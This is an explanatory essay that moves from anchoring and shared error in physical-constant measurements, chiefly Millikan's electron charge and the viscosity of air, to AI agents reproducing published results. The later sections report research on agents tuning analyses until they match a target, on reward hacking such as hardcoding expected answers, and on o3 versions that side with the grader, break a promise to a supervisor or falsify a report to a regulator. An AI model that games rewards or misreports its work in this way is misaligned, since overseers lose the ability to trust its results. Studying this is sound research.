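If all five laboratories had used a faulty reference weight that raised every result by 0.010, the average would rise by the same amount. Each result's difference from the average would not change, so the Birge ratio would still be 1.70. The ratio cannot detect an error that all the results share. It also cannot identify the cause of close agreement. The first 14 distances to the Large Magellanic Cloud that Schaefer examined have a ratio of 0.48, which could come from anchoring, shared data or error bars that were too large.

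### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Scatter compared with the error bars | Published values over time |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters adjust towards the latest value | Too tight | Smooth climb, with smaller and smaller steps |
| Experimenters reject results far from a fixed reference value | Too tight | Little change, then a jump when the reference changes |
| Experiments share an input or method | Too tight if the error bars include the shared error, otherwise about right | Little change, then a jump when someone corrects the input or changes the method |
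| Error bars are too small, but errors are independent | Too wide | No steady trend, but frequent large disagreements |
| Compilers average old and new results openly | About right for the individual results | Smooth climb in the averages only |

Several explanations may be true at once, and their effects can hide each other. If error bars are too small and experimenters also adjust their results, the Birge ratio may be close to 1. A shared error can also produce a smooth climb if laboratories correct it at different times, or if the instrument changes slowly.

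The best way to separate shared inputs from anchoring is to recalculate the old results from the original papers with the corrected input. The input was enough to explain the error if the results then agree with the modern value, but something else was involved if they are still wrong in the same direction. Birge did some of this for the speed of light in 1941. He corrected Michelson's treatment of the air the light had passed through, and revised Rosa and Dorsey's result again. The average of his eight values was still too low, but he could correct only the errors he knew about.

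### The distance to the centre of the galaxy

Several astronomers suspected a bandwagon effect in measurements of the distance from the Sun to the centre of our galaxy. Malkin (2013) tested this in *Analysis of Determinations of the Distance*, using 52 values published between 1992 and 2011. He looked for a trend, reasoning that if astronomers were publishing only results close to an accepted value that was wrong, the published results should still move gradually towards the true value.

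He found a change of −0.0045 ± 0.0103 kiloparsecs per year, which is consistent with no change (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). An earlier analysis had found a strong upward trend, but it left out several high values from the early years and several low ones from the later years.

Malkin's test is not very sensitive. A rise of 0.3 kiloparsecs over 20 years would still be within two error bars of his result. The test would also miss a group of astronomers who all stayed close to a fixed wrong value, because their results would show no trend.

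Since 1986 the International Astronomical Union had recommended a distance of 8.5 kiloparsecs, yet 45 of the 52 results in his table were below it, and their average was about 8.0. The Birge ratio is about 1.1, so the results also did not agree more closely than their stated errors would imply. Astronomers may still have influenced one another, but the official value did not keep their results at 8.5 kiloparsecs.

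De Grijs and Bono (2016), in a later paper in the *Clustering of Local Group distances* series, collected 273 estimates going back to 1918 and found 32 papers from Malkin's period that he had missed. They saw no sign of important publication bias in the direct measurements, or in the estimates since 1990 that locate the centre from the distribution of stars around it. They recommended a distance of 8.3 kiloparsecs and concluded that the official value should come down.

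## What measurements of the electron charge after Millikan show

The electron charge is a better test of anchoring than the distance to the centre of the galaxy, because its true value is now known. Since 2019 the international system of units has defined it as exactly 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Physicists in Millikan's time usually gave it in electrostatic units (esu), in which it is 4.803 × 10⁻¹⁰. Millikan's value was 4.774 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu, or 1.5924 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, which is about 0.6% too low.

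### The oil-drop method

*Millikan Measures the Electron's Charge*, in the magazine *Physics*, describes the apparatus that Millikan designed with his student Harvey Fletcher. They sprayed a mist of clock oil into a chamber, and a few droplets fell through a pinhole into the space between two horizontal metal plates. Millikan watched one droplet through a telescope and timed its fall between two marks. He then applied a high voltage to the plates, which pulled the charged droplet upwards, and timed its rise. X-rays ionized the air, so the droplet sometimes gained or lost charge, and he could measure the same droplet again.

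A falling droplet quickly reaches a steady speed, v₁, at which the drag of the air balances its weight. Stokes's law gives the drag on a small sphere as 6πηav, where η is the viscosity of the air, a is the radius and v is the speed. If σ is the density of the oil, ρ the density of the air and g the acceleration due to gravity, then

(4/3)πa³(σ − ρ)g = 6πηav₁, so a = √(9ηv₁ / 2(σ − ρ)g)

Millikan could therefore calculate the radius, which was too small to measure directly, from the speed of the fall. With an electric field F switched on, the droplet rises at a speed v₂. The electric force on its charge q now has to balance both the weight and the drag:

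qF = 6πηa(v₁ + v₂)

The viscosity η appears once in this equation and again, as a square root, in the radius, so the calculated charge is proportional to η to the power 3/2. If the assumed viscosity is 0.4% too low, the calculated charge is 0.6% too low.

The method measures the total charge on a droplet, usually that of many electrons. Millikan printed the full record of several droplets in *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant* (1913). Droplet number 6 fell 10.21 millimetres in about 11.9 seconds. Over 45 minutes it carried 13 successive charges, and its time to rise the same distance varied between 20 and 500 seconds. All 13 charges were whole multiples, from 16 to 25, of a single unit, and the 13 estimates of that unit agreed to within 0.6%.

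Millikan also had to correct Stokes's law, which treats air as continuous. Very small droplets fall faster than the law predicts because they are not much larger than the gaps between air molecules. He found the size of this effect by repeating the measurement at lower air pressures. For the 23 droplets behind his final value, the effect ranged from 1.3% to 5.6%.

### The viscosity of air

Millikan (1910) wrote that only the measurement of the viscosity of air limited the accuracy of his method. In 1913 he warned that an error of 0.5% in the viscosity would cause an error of 0.75% in the charge, which is close to what happened.

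To guard against error in the viscosity of air, Millikan used new measurements by two physicists, Rapp and Gilchrist, who worked by different methods and each finished without knowing the other's result. The two values agreed to within 1 part in 600. Millikan added what he considered the best earlier measurement by each of three other methods. All five values were within 0.1% of their average, 1.824 × 10⁻⁴ in CGS units, and he concluded that the viscosity was known to better than 0.1%. The true viscosity is about 0.4% higher than that average.

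He had also rejected several German measurements that were about 1.3% above his average, arguing that the tubes used were too narrow for accurate work. He added that the results agreed with one another partly because several of the experimenters had used the same tube. He was probably right about those measurements, which were further above the true value than his average was below it. But he was choosing among published values, and the ones he kept were all too low.

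Millikan's final value of the charge, published in 1917, relied on a single new measurement of the viscosity of air, made by Harrington in Chicago. Millikan dismissed careful measurements by Vogel in Berlin and Gille in Halle as less reliable, according to Kirchner's *Методы определения атомных констант* (Methods of determining atomic constants, 1940), the Russian translation of a review published in German in 1939. Vogel's and Gille's values were both about 0.5% higher than Harrington's. Nobody publicly questioned Harrington's value until 1932, when K. Shiba pointed out that it was probably too low. Five new measurements followed between 1936 and 1938.

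The table gives the viscosities that Kirchner lists and the charge calculated from each with Millikan's other data unchanged. The starting point is 4.770 rather than 4.774 because physicists had by then made small corrections for the speed of light and the electrical units.

| Measurement of viscosity | Viscosity at 23 °C (10⁻⁴ g/cm·s) | Charge from Millikan's droplets (10⁻¹⁰ esu) |
|---|---|---|
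| Vogel, 1913 | 1.833 | 4.810 |
| Gille, 1914 | 1.831 | 4.803 |
| Harrington, 1916 | 1.8227 | 4.770 |
| Kellström, 1936 | 1.8349 | 4.818 |
| Bond, 1936 | 1.8338 | 4.814 |
| Houston, 1937 | 1.8292 | 4.796 |
| Rigden, 1938 | 1.8303 | 4.800 |
| Banerji and Pattanaik, 1938 | 1.8333 | 4.812 |

The five new viscosities average 1.832. Dunnington's *Атомные константы* (Atomic constants, 1940), also a translation of a 1939 review, used a similar average to recalculate Millikan's result as 4.806 ± 0.005. The modern value is within that error bar, so the viscosity alone can explain Millikan's error.

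NIST, the US standards institute, traces the low viscosity value to a subtle experimental mistake by Harrington, Millikan's student. That mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because the five measurements that Millikan averaged in 1913 were almost as low, and Harrington made none of them. Dunnington found the gap between the old and new viscosities hard to explain. The way Millikan selected measurements may have contributed, but Rapp and Gilchrist both got low values without knowing each other's results.

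Millikan reported the same charge, 4.774, in 1913 and 1917, although the viscosity he used in 1917, from Harrington, was 0.07% lower. That change alone would have reduced the charge by about 0.005, so something else in the new measurements must have offset it. This could easily be chance, since 0.005 is no larger than Millikan's stated error.

### The droplets Millikan left out

The best-known accusation against Millikan is that he selected his data. His 1913 paper reports 58 droplets and emphasizes that these were "all of the drops experimented upon during 60 consecutive days". In a 1917 book, he added that he had not omitted any. But his notebooks record 175 droplets, according to the SHiPS Resource Center's *Flirting with Fraud*, a teaching resource on scientific misconduct.

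The historian Gerald Holton drew attention to the missing droplets in 1978. During his experiments, Millikan was in a long dispute with Felix Ehrenhaft of the University of Vienna, who believed he had found charges smaller than the electron's, so Millikan had a motive to leave out droplets that seemed to support Ehrenhaft. Allan Franklin, who named the bandwagon effect, later examined the excluded data and concluded that leaving them out made the results look more consistent but hardly changed the value of the charge.

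David Goodstein, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, defends Millikan more strongly. His *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan* (2000) discusses the accusation of fraud, and he told *Physics* that Millikan excluded droplets because the observations were incomplete, not because the charges were wrong. On this reading, "all of the drops" means all those with a complete set of observations. This is a generous interpretation, since most readers would take the sentence literally.

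Millikan's value was too low because he used the wrong viscosity for air, not because he omitted droplets. The wrong viscosity affected every droplet in the same way, and correcting it removes the error. The average from his 23 best droplets also differed from the average of all 58 by less than 0.05%. His arithmetic was not at fault either. *Revisiting Millikan's Oil-Drop Experiment* (Pearson, 2005) reanalysed the published data with a spreadsheet and got almost exactly the same value.

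The dispute is also about something different from anchoring, because it concerns which of his own data a scientist may discard.

### The published values

| Year | Source of the value | Method | Charge (10⁻¹⁰ esu) | Difference from the modern value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drop | 4.774 ± 0.009 | −0.61% |
| 1917 | Millikan | Oil drop | 4.774 ± 0.005 | −0.61% |
| 1925 | Mattauch | Oil drop | 4.758 | −0.94% |
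| 1928 | Wadlund | X-ray | 4.774 ± 0.007 | −0.61% |
| 1929 | Birge | Review | 4.770 ± 0.005 | −0.69% |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-ray | 4.793 ± 0.015 | −0.21% |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-ray | 4.806 ± 0.003 | +0.06% |
| 1935 | Bäcklin | X-ray | 4.805 ± 0.002 | +0.04% |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-ray | 4.8036 ± 0.0005 | +0.01% |
| 1935 | Söderman | X-ray | 4.806 ± 0.003 | +0.06% |
| 1936 | Kellström | Millikan's data, new viscosity | 4.818 ± 0.011 | +0.31% |
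| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drop, new viscosity | 4.800 ± 0.008 | −0.07% |
| 1937 | von Friesen | Electron diffraction | 4.796 ± 0.005 | −0.15% |
| 1937 | Birge | Review | 4.8029 ± 0.0005 | −0.01% |
| 1939 | Dunnington | X-ray, recalculated | 4.8025 ± 0.0004 | −0.01% |

Most of these values are in SciPython's list, but several entries need care. SciPython gives Millikan's charge as 1.5920 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, although his 4.774 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu converts to 1.5924. Its value for Bäcklin and Flemberg is 4.752 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu, which would make their 1936 experiment the least accurate since Mattauch's. Kirchner reports that they published 4.800, using Kellström's new viscosity. Using Harrington's old viscosity instead gives 4.752, so SciPython's entry seems to be the same experiment calculated with the old viscosity.

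Kellström measured the viscosity of air and did not make a new measurement of the charge. Kellström's value for the charge matches what Millikan's droplet data give with that viscosity. The two reviews by Birge and the one by Dunnington also reuse other people's data, so the table has fewer independent experiments than rows.

The error bars are also hard to compare. Kirchner complains that some physicists stated the largest error they thought possible, while others stated the "probable error", which the true error should exceed about half the time. Sources also disagree on Millikan's error bar for 1917. Kirchner gives 0.005 and describes it as a maximum, NIST gives 0.002, and SciPython's figure is equivalent to about 0.010. The modern value is therefore between 3 and 15 error bars from Millikan's, depending on the source.

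### X-rays or oil drops

The X-ray method measures the charge indirectly. Depositing one mole of silver from a solution takes a known amount of charge, the Faraday constant. Dividing that charge by the number of atoms in a mole, the Avogadro constant, gives the charge per atom, which is the charge of one electron.

To find the Avogadro constant, physicists measured the spacing between layers of atoms in a crystal such as calcite. The spacing gives the volume that each molecule occupies, and the density and molecular weight then give the number of molecules in a mole. Kirchner's figures for calcite lead to 6.022 × 10²³. The Faraday constant is about 96,490 coulombs, so the electron charge is

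96,490 / (6.022 × 10²³) = 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs

X-rays reflect from a crystal at angles that depend on the ratio of their wavelength to the spacing between the crystal's layers of atoms, so anyone who knows the wavelength can calculate the spacing. Earlier physicists had calculated the spacing using Millikan's charge and then derived wavelengths from it, so those wavelengths included his error. Arthur Compton and Richard Doan found that X-rays striking an ordinary ruled grating at a very shallow angle also form a diffraction pattern. Physicists could then calculate the wavelength from the angles and the distance between the grating's lines, without using Millikan's charge.

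Erik Bäcklin in Sweden and Joyce Bearden in the United States each developed the technique. They found wavelengths about 0.2% longer than those on the standard scale. The volume per molecule depends on the cube of the spacing, so a 0.2% difference in wavelength becomes a 0.6% difference in the charge.

Birge had to choose between the two methods for his 1929 review. According to Kirchner, he rejected Bäcklin's value as "suspiciously high", partly because it came from pioneering work likely to contain unknown systematic errors. He then averaged Millikan's value with another X-ray result, probably Wadlund's, which agreed with Millikan's but came from an equally new kind of measurement. Birge seems to have applied the objection only to the X-ray result that disagreed with Millikan.

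However, leaving out Bäcklin's value made little difference to the recommended number, which was about 0.033 too low. With the error bars in the table above, including it would have raised the average by less than 0.002, because the measurement was too imprecise to count for much. It mattered as a warning, and Birge told readers in his review that they could ignore it.

Millikan also stood by his 1917 value. In *The most probable 1930 values of the electron and related constants* (1930), he concluded that it needed only the small corrections for the speed of light and the ohm, and gave 4.770 ± 0.005.

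Bearden's more precise measurement in 1931 was harder to ignore. Physicists who still trusted the oil drops had to explain why the X-ray values were too high, and the most plausible explanation was a flaw in the crystals. Real crystals consist of many tiny blocks at slightly different angles. X-rays also reflect mainly from a thin layer at the surface, whereas the density describes the whole crystal. If the atoms near the surface were 0.2% further apart than those inside, the X-ray method would give too high a charge even if every measurement was accurate.

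Kirchner describes how several physicists tested this idea:

- Allison studied reflections that reach deeper into the crystal and found no change in the spacing.
- DuMond and Bollman sent X-rays right through a thin calcite plate. The angles agreed with those from the surface to within 0.01%.
- Tu compared calcite, rock salt, potassium chloride and diamond. Their block structures differ greatly, but all four gave the same result.
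- DuMond and Bollman then ground calcite into a powder so fine that whole grains reflected the X-rays, and measured the spacing and the density on the same sample. Any effect on the charge was at most about 0.1%.

The gratings might also have been at fault. Söderman and Tyrén checked this by photographing X-ray lines from aluminium alongside ultraviolet lines of known wavelength. Their X-ray wavelengths differed from Bäcklin's by less than 0.01%. By the mid-1930s physicists had no plausible explanation left for the X-ray values being 0.6% too high, and they turned to the viscosity of air.

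There is little sign that the X-ray value of the charge influenced the five new viscosity measurements, although anyone measuring the viscosity after 1931 could work out that a result of about 1.831 would reconcile the two methods. Kellström's paper was even called *Viscosity of Air and the Electronic Charge*. But the five results range from 1.829 to 1.835 and do not cluster around 1.831, and Vogel and Gille had also found high values more than a decade before the first X-ray measurements of the charge.

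Millikan accepted the correction but chose Houston's viscosity, the lowest of the five, which gave him 4.796. This kept his new value as close as possible to his old one. It may also have been a reasonable technical choice, since Kirchner thought Houston's and Kellström's measurements were perhaps the best of the new ones. Those two results differed enough to change the calculated charge by almost 0.5%. The oil-drop method could therefore confirm the X-ray value but could no longer match its precision.

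One disagreement remained in 1939. Dunnington compared eleven kinds of experiment and found that several, including measurements of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio and von Friesen's electron diffraction, seemed to favour about 4.796 over 4.803. He suspected an error in one of the formulas of atomic physics. But calculating the charge from these experiments required a value for Planck's constant, and the one he assumed was about 0.24% too low, which made the results appear closer to Millikan's. With the modern constant, the charge-to-mass measurements also give 4.803, and the results that disagree are direct measurements of the ratio of Planck's constant to the charge.

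### What remains of Feynman's story

The published values fell or stayed level before they rose, unlike the steady climb that Feynman described. Mattauch's 1925 result, with the same value for the viscosity of air as Millikan's, was lower than Millikan's by three of Millikan's error bars. Wadlund's was the same as Millikan's, and Birge's was slightly lower. Bäcklin's first value then covered about two-thirds of the gap to the modern value, and Bearden's closed the rest two years later. Apart from Kellström's recalculation, later values stayed within about 0.15% of the modern one.

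Bearden's result is especially hard to reconcile with a gradual climb. If he had given Bäcklin's 4.793 a weight of 0.7, as in the earlier anchoring example, then to publish 4.806 he would have had to measure about 4.836, which is too high by more than ten of his error bars. It is much more likely that he published roughly what he measured, even though Birge had just rejected a value lower than his as too high.

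The two results that SciPython considers tied to Millikan's are probably Wadlund's result and Bäcklin's first one. Wadlund's is the better example because it matched Millikan's value exactly and was below the modern value by about four times its own error bar, as we would expect if Wadlund had stopped looking for errors once the numbers matched. But a mistake in a new technique could have the same effect, and one result is not enough to tell which happened. Bäcklin's is a poor example because its error bar includes the modern value and it was the measurement that first cast doubt on Millikan's.

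Feynman was more accurate about the influence of Millikan's reputation. Kirchner, who measured atomic constants himself, wrote that students had repeated the oil-drop experiment countless times, yet for 15 years nobody seriously checked all of its sources of error. He blamed Millikan's authority and the very small error bar. Even after Bäcklin's result, many physicists kept the old value, and it took almost eight more years to prove that the mistake was in Millikan's work. The accepted value discouraged people from checking the viscosity and affected which results a reviewer believed. There is much less evidence that it changed the numbers experimenters published.

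The published papers cannot rule this out completely, because they do not record results that someone corrected or abandoned before publication. A case from the end of the dispute shows how hard such decisions are to judge. Ishida, Fukushima and Suetsuga repeated the oil-drop experiment with 31 droplets and about 1,000 speed measurements. With the new viscosity, their data gave 4.845 ± 0.004, far above the X-ray value. Dunnington thought the work looked careful, but he left it out because Ishida told him privately that there might be an error in the voltage. Including it would have raised his oil-drop average from 4.804 to about 4.825. The voltage may well have been wrong, but nobody knows whether Ishida would have questioned it if the result had been 4.803.

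## The case that agents rewarded for a match will tune until they match

An AI agent reproducing a published result faces choices much like a physicist's choice of whether to question a voltage, but the agent can try dozens of alternatives in an afternoon. People who expect agents to tune their results argue that each try takes little effort and that the reward depends only on whether the final number matches.

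### How often repeated tries produce a match

Suppose a paper reports that a method for classifying images is 82.0% accurate, but the true figure is 80.0%. Perhaps its authors made a mistake in the evaluation, or reported their luckiest run. An agent tries to reproduce the result, and anything from 81.5% to 82.5% counts as a match.

The paper leaves several choices open. It may not specify the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. It may also omit how to crop the images, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), which checkpoint to evaluate, or how to split the data between training and testing. The common options are all defensible, and each gives a slightly different accuracy. Suppose these accuracies are normally distributed with a mean of 80.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0.

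A match has to be between 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations above the average. For a single try, the probability is

p = Φ(2.5) − Φ(1.5) = 0.994 − 0.933 = 0.061

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z standard deviations. If the agent makes up to n independent tries and stops at the first match, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That is 0.71 for twenty tries and 0.96 for fifty. Eleven tries already give it an almost even chance of matching a number that is wrong, using only choices that a reviewer would accept.

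Real tries are rarely independent. If the agent changes only the random seed, all its results share the effects of the same cropping, learning rate and data split. If these shared choices account for three-quarters of the variance, changing the seed moves the result by only about 0.5 around a level set by the other choices.

| Number of tries | Chance of a match if tries are independent | Chance if three-quarters of the variance is shared |
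|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

When an agent's tries are correlated, going from twenty to fifty adds little to the chance of a match, because the choices the tries share have usually either put the published value within reach or ruled it out.

An experiment with financial data shows how strong the correlation can be. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 coding agents test the same six hypotheses about trading in a large US stock fund. For the trend in trading volume, the choice between counting dollars and counting shares explained 95% of the variance between agents. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but among agents that made the same choice it spanned at most 0.25. An agent could rerun that analysis many times with small changes and get almost the same answer, then get a very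 different one by switching from shares to dollars. No choice was as dominant for the realized spread, a measure of trading costs, where the most important choice explained only 14% of the variance.

Correlation is therefore less of an obstacle to an agent that notices which choices matter. Suppose the scatter in the image example comes from ten yes-or-no choices, and the higher-scoring option in each adds 0.63 points. The agent starts at 80.0, with five choices already on the higher-scoring option. It changes one choice at a time and keeps each change that moves the result towards 82.0. Three successful changes bring it to 81.9. This takes between five and six further runs on average, and at most eight, whereas picking all ten settings at random would take about 23 on average. Engineers use the same kind of search to make models more accurate, so an agent trained on their work would not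 need to invent it.

The result depends heavily on the tolerance. With the 5% band that Salunkhe and colleagues use when a paper states no tolerance, anything from 77.9 to 86.1 would match, and a single try would succeed 98% of the time. The agent would have no reason to tune, but nobody could tell from its match that the paper's figure is two points too high.

### How agents explore real data

The image example assumes that defensible choices can produce the wrong number and that an agent's search will move towards it. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested something similar in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* by giving agents a belief instead of a target. They chose four questions on which researchers disagree, such as whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each agent received a short paragraph stating a belief, such as a pro- or anti-immigration view, and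 an instruction to analyze the data rigorously. The instructions did not ask for any particular result.

Each agent fitted ten statistical models and used the results to choose the next ten. After ten rounds, it picked one of its 100 analyses to report. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each belief on each question, which gave 160 reports.

Agents with opposite beliefs reported different conclusions on all four questions. On immigration, the average gap between the two sides was 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human research teams with opposing views who analyzed the same survey. The agents' results were nearly identical after the first round. The gap grew as the agents chose which models to try next, and grew again when they chose which one to report. A gap of 0.008 remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and attitudes to welfare.

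The agents' notes show how this happened. Agents on both sides found that simple models gave a slightly negative effect of immigration on support for welfare. An anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent finding, while a pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and added controls for them. Adding controls was reasonable, but only the agent that disliked the result did it, much like the physicists who checked unexpected results more carefully.

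A separate AI reviewer accepted 137 of the 160 reports, finding no major error in them. Miao and colleagues also gave 40 of the analyses to people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field, and 31 were accepted by at least two of their three reviewers. The human reviewers' approval is weaker evidence of quality than it sounds, because they agreed with one another only modestly and saw only a summary of each analysis, which is usually all that readers of a published paper have.

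These agents were offered no reward and had no published value to match. Such a value is a more precise target than a belief about the direction of an effect, so it could guide an agent's search more closely, or it could make the agent more careful to avoid appearing to cheat.

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both agents had to stay within defensible choices, and both succeeded. The first found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068).

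The second agent's estimate was close to zero, but its interval, in the same units, ran from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The two results are therefore compatible, and the second agent reached its goal partly by choosing a less precise analysis. Low precision could also help an agent rewarded for a match, because results that scatter more widely are more likely to land on a distant target.

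### The m-value

Miao and colleagues also propose a way to measure how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run on the same data. They call it the m-value, short for multiverse value. If t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those without major errors, then

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

An m-value of 0.04 means that 2% of the analyses gave a result at least as extreme in the same direction. The m-value compares a result with those from other analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value compares it with what the same analysis would give on new data.

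To estimate it, Miao and colleagues had agents with favourable, unfavourable and neutral beliefs run thousands of analyses, and kept those that passed review. For the immigration question they kept 4,392 of more than 6,000, at a total cost of about $100. The middle 95% of the results ran from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. On the scale of effect sizes, that range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

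In the image example, the published accuracy of 82.0% is two standard deviations above the average variant, so its m-value is 0.046. Someone who ran the variants would have a reason to suspect the paper. But if an agent tunes its result and stops at 81.6%, the m-value is 0.11, which is unremarkable. If the agent makes random tries and stops at its first match, only about 31% of its matches will have an m-value below 0.05. The m-value is therefore more useful for detecting an unusual target than for detecting an agent that stopped just inside the tolerance.

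Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for the human teams' analyses of immigration and welfare. If the teams had reported typical analyses, 5% of the m-values would have been below 0.05, but 13.5% were. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' m-values were below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

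Another possible explanation is that an ordinary human analysis might look extreme because the agents' analyses covered too narrow a range. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that none of the agents' analyses used, and Gao and Xiao found that their agents explored a narrower range of choices than human researchers do. Miao and colleagues repeated the calculation with agents from a different company and got very similar m-values, but both sets of agents may overlook the same methods.

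### What a match reward favours

Suppose a developer trains a model on reproduction tasks and rewards it only when its result matches the published one. An agent that follows the method faithfully but gets a different result earns nothing. In the image example, an agent that follows the method once and reports the result earns the reward 6% of the time, while one that tries as many as twenty times independently earns it 71% of the time.

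In the training method described earlier, a program compares several attempts at the same task and standardizes their rewards. If seven of eight attempts are faithful misses and one is a tuned match, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The tuned attempt gets a weight of +2.6 and each faithful one −0.4, so training makes tuning more likely and faithful work less likely. If all eight attempts miss, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task, so training does not reinforce faithful work in that case either.

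A simplified version of training shows how quickly tuning could spread. Suppose that 10% of attempts are tuned, using twenty tries each, and the rest use one. The developer keeps only the attempts that match and trains the model to imitate them. Tuned attempts are about twelve times as likely to match, so they make up 57% of those kept. If the model then tunes in 57% of its attempts, the next round raises the share to 94%. Real training methods change the model much more gradually, but they also favor tuning.

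Tuning also increases an agent's expected reward when the paper is right, if the tolerance is narrow. With a correct target of 80.0, a single try matches 38% of the time, and at least one of twenty tries almost always matches. The share of tuned attempts would then rise from 10% to 22% after one round and 43% after two. Correct targets therefore do not necessarily cancel the effect of wrong ones. With a wide tolerance, they would at least stop encouraging tuning, because most single tries would match.

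The pressure to tune comes from published numbers that the published method does not reliably produce, so a wrong number need not encourage tuning. Gao and Xiao had agents examine the analytical choices behind ten published studies from a leading management journal. In three of them, a reviewing agent rated the paper's own main choice as invalid. Yet all ten original estimates could be recomputed from the authors' materials, so an agent could have matched even the doubtful ones honestly.

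The argument also depends on agents already doing some tuning when training begins, since training cannot reinforce behaviour that never occurs. This is probably a safe assumption. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current AI systems as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as training on the test set or writing the expected answers into the code. Agents must also be able to make extra attempts easily. A strict limit on computing time would help limit tuning, but it would also prevent an agent from repeating an experiment to measure how much its results vary.

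An agent could learn to tune its results toward a published value as an ordinary part of debugging, without intending to deceive anyone. Its first result is often wrong because of a real bug, and it should look for that bug. If it keeps changing things until the number agrees, it will often end up with a correct reproduction, and the reward will reinforce the habit. When the published value is wrong, the same habit leads the agent to tune its result until it matches the wrong value.

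Human experimenters have more reason than agents to avoid adjusting a result to fit the accepted value. If that value turns out to be wrong, later measurements will expose the mistake, and the experimenter's reputation may suffer. Under a match reward, an agent gets its score as soon as it submits the number, and nobody goes back years later to correct the training.

Physicists also had far fewer tries. Millikan spent 60 days on the 58 droplets in his 1913 paper. More recently, according to Gao and Xiao, a study in which 164 human teams tested six hypotheses about financial markets took the equivalent of 27 years of work. Gao and Xiao's version with 150 agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, including two rounds of revision. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, 100 analyses took one agent about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

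Miao and colleagues point out that a program can record every analysis an agent tries, whereas human researchers rarely keep a record of what they discarded. This makes tuning easier to detect in agents than in people, provided that someone keeps the logs and checks them.

Machine learning research on recommender systems, which predict how much someone will like a film or a product, offers an example of people putting their effort where the rewards were. Researchers compared their new methods with baselines, the results of older methods on the same data. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019), by Steffen Rendle, Li Zhang and Yehuda Koren, shows that numerous papers over five years used baseline figures for a popular set of film ratings that were worse than the older methods could achieve. When Rendle, Zhang and Koren set up one of those methods, matrix factorization, more carefully,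 it beat its own published figures and every newer method that had reported results on the data.

Those researchers had a strong reason to improve their own methods and little reason to improve competing ones, so weak results for the competing methods were repeated from paper to paper, even though no one had tuned anything to match a number. A reward for matching would have made this worse, because an agent that set up the old method properly would have got a better result than the published one, failed to match it and received no reward.

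### Whether training teaches models to serve the grader

The calculations above predict what training should favour, but a model could still earn its rewards by learning to do what its users want. This motive is hard to distinguish from reward-seeking, because both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards what the users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives by changing what models believed about the grader.

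Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader preferred a compact way of writing lists in the programming language Python, and users preferred an ordinary loop. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. If the first copy used the compact form in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap of 70 percentage points would show that the model was following the grader's preference over the users'. Giving the grader and users opposite preferences matters because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

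Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the developer's leadership. It identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training of that model.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones. The versions differed much less when the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, such as one between users and the company's leadership. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, although the increase was small or uncertain on some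 tests.

The clearest result came from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking that promise. Højmark and colleagues trained some copies to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, and others to believe the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
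|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to a regulator, showed the same pattern. If a model like this learned that its grader rewarded numbers within a tolerance, its developers' wish for a faithful report might have little effect. This is an inference, because Højmark and colleagues did not test reproductions of published results, and the public release of o3 also had safety training.

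They also examined models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. On the choice between compact lists and loops, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in another, Kimi K2.5. Rewarding one kind of cheating may therefore make models more attentive to graders in general, but by amounts that differ greatly between models.

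The effect also does not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is evidently not enough by itself to produce a measurable preference for the grader.

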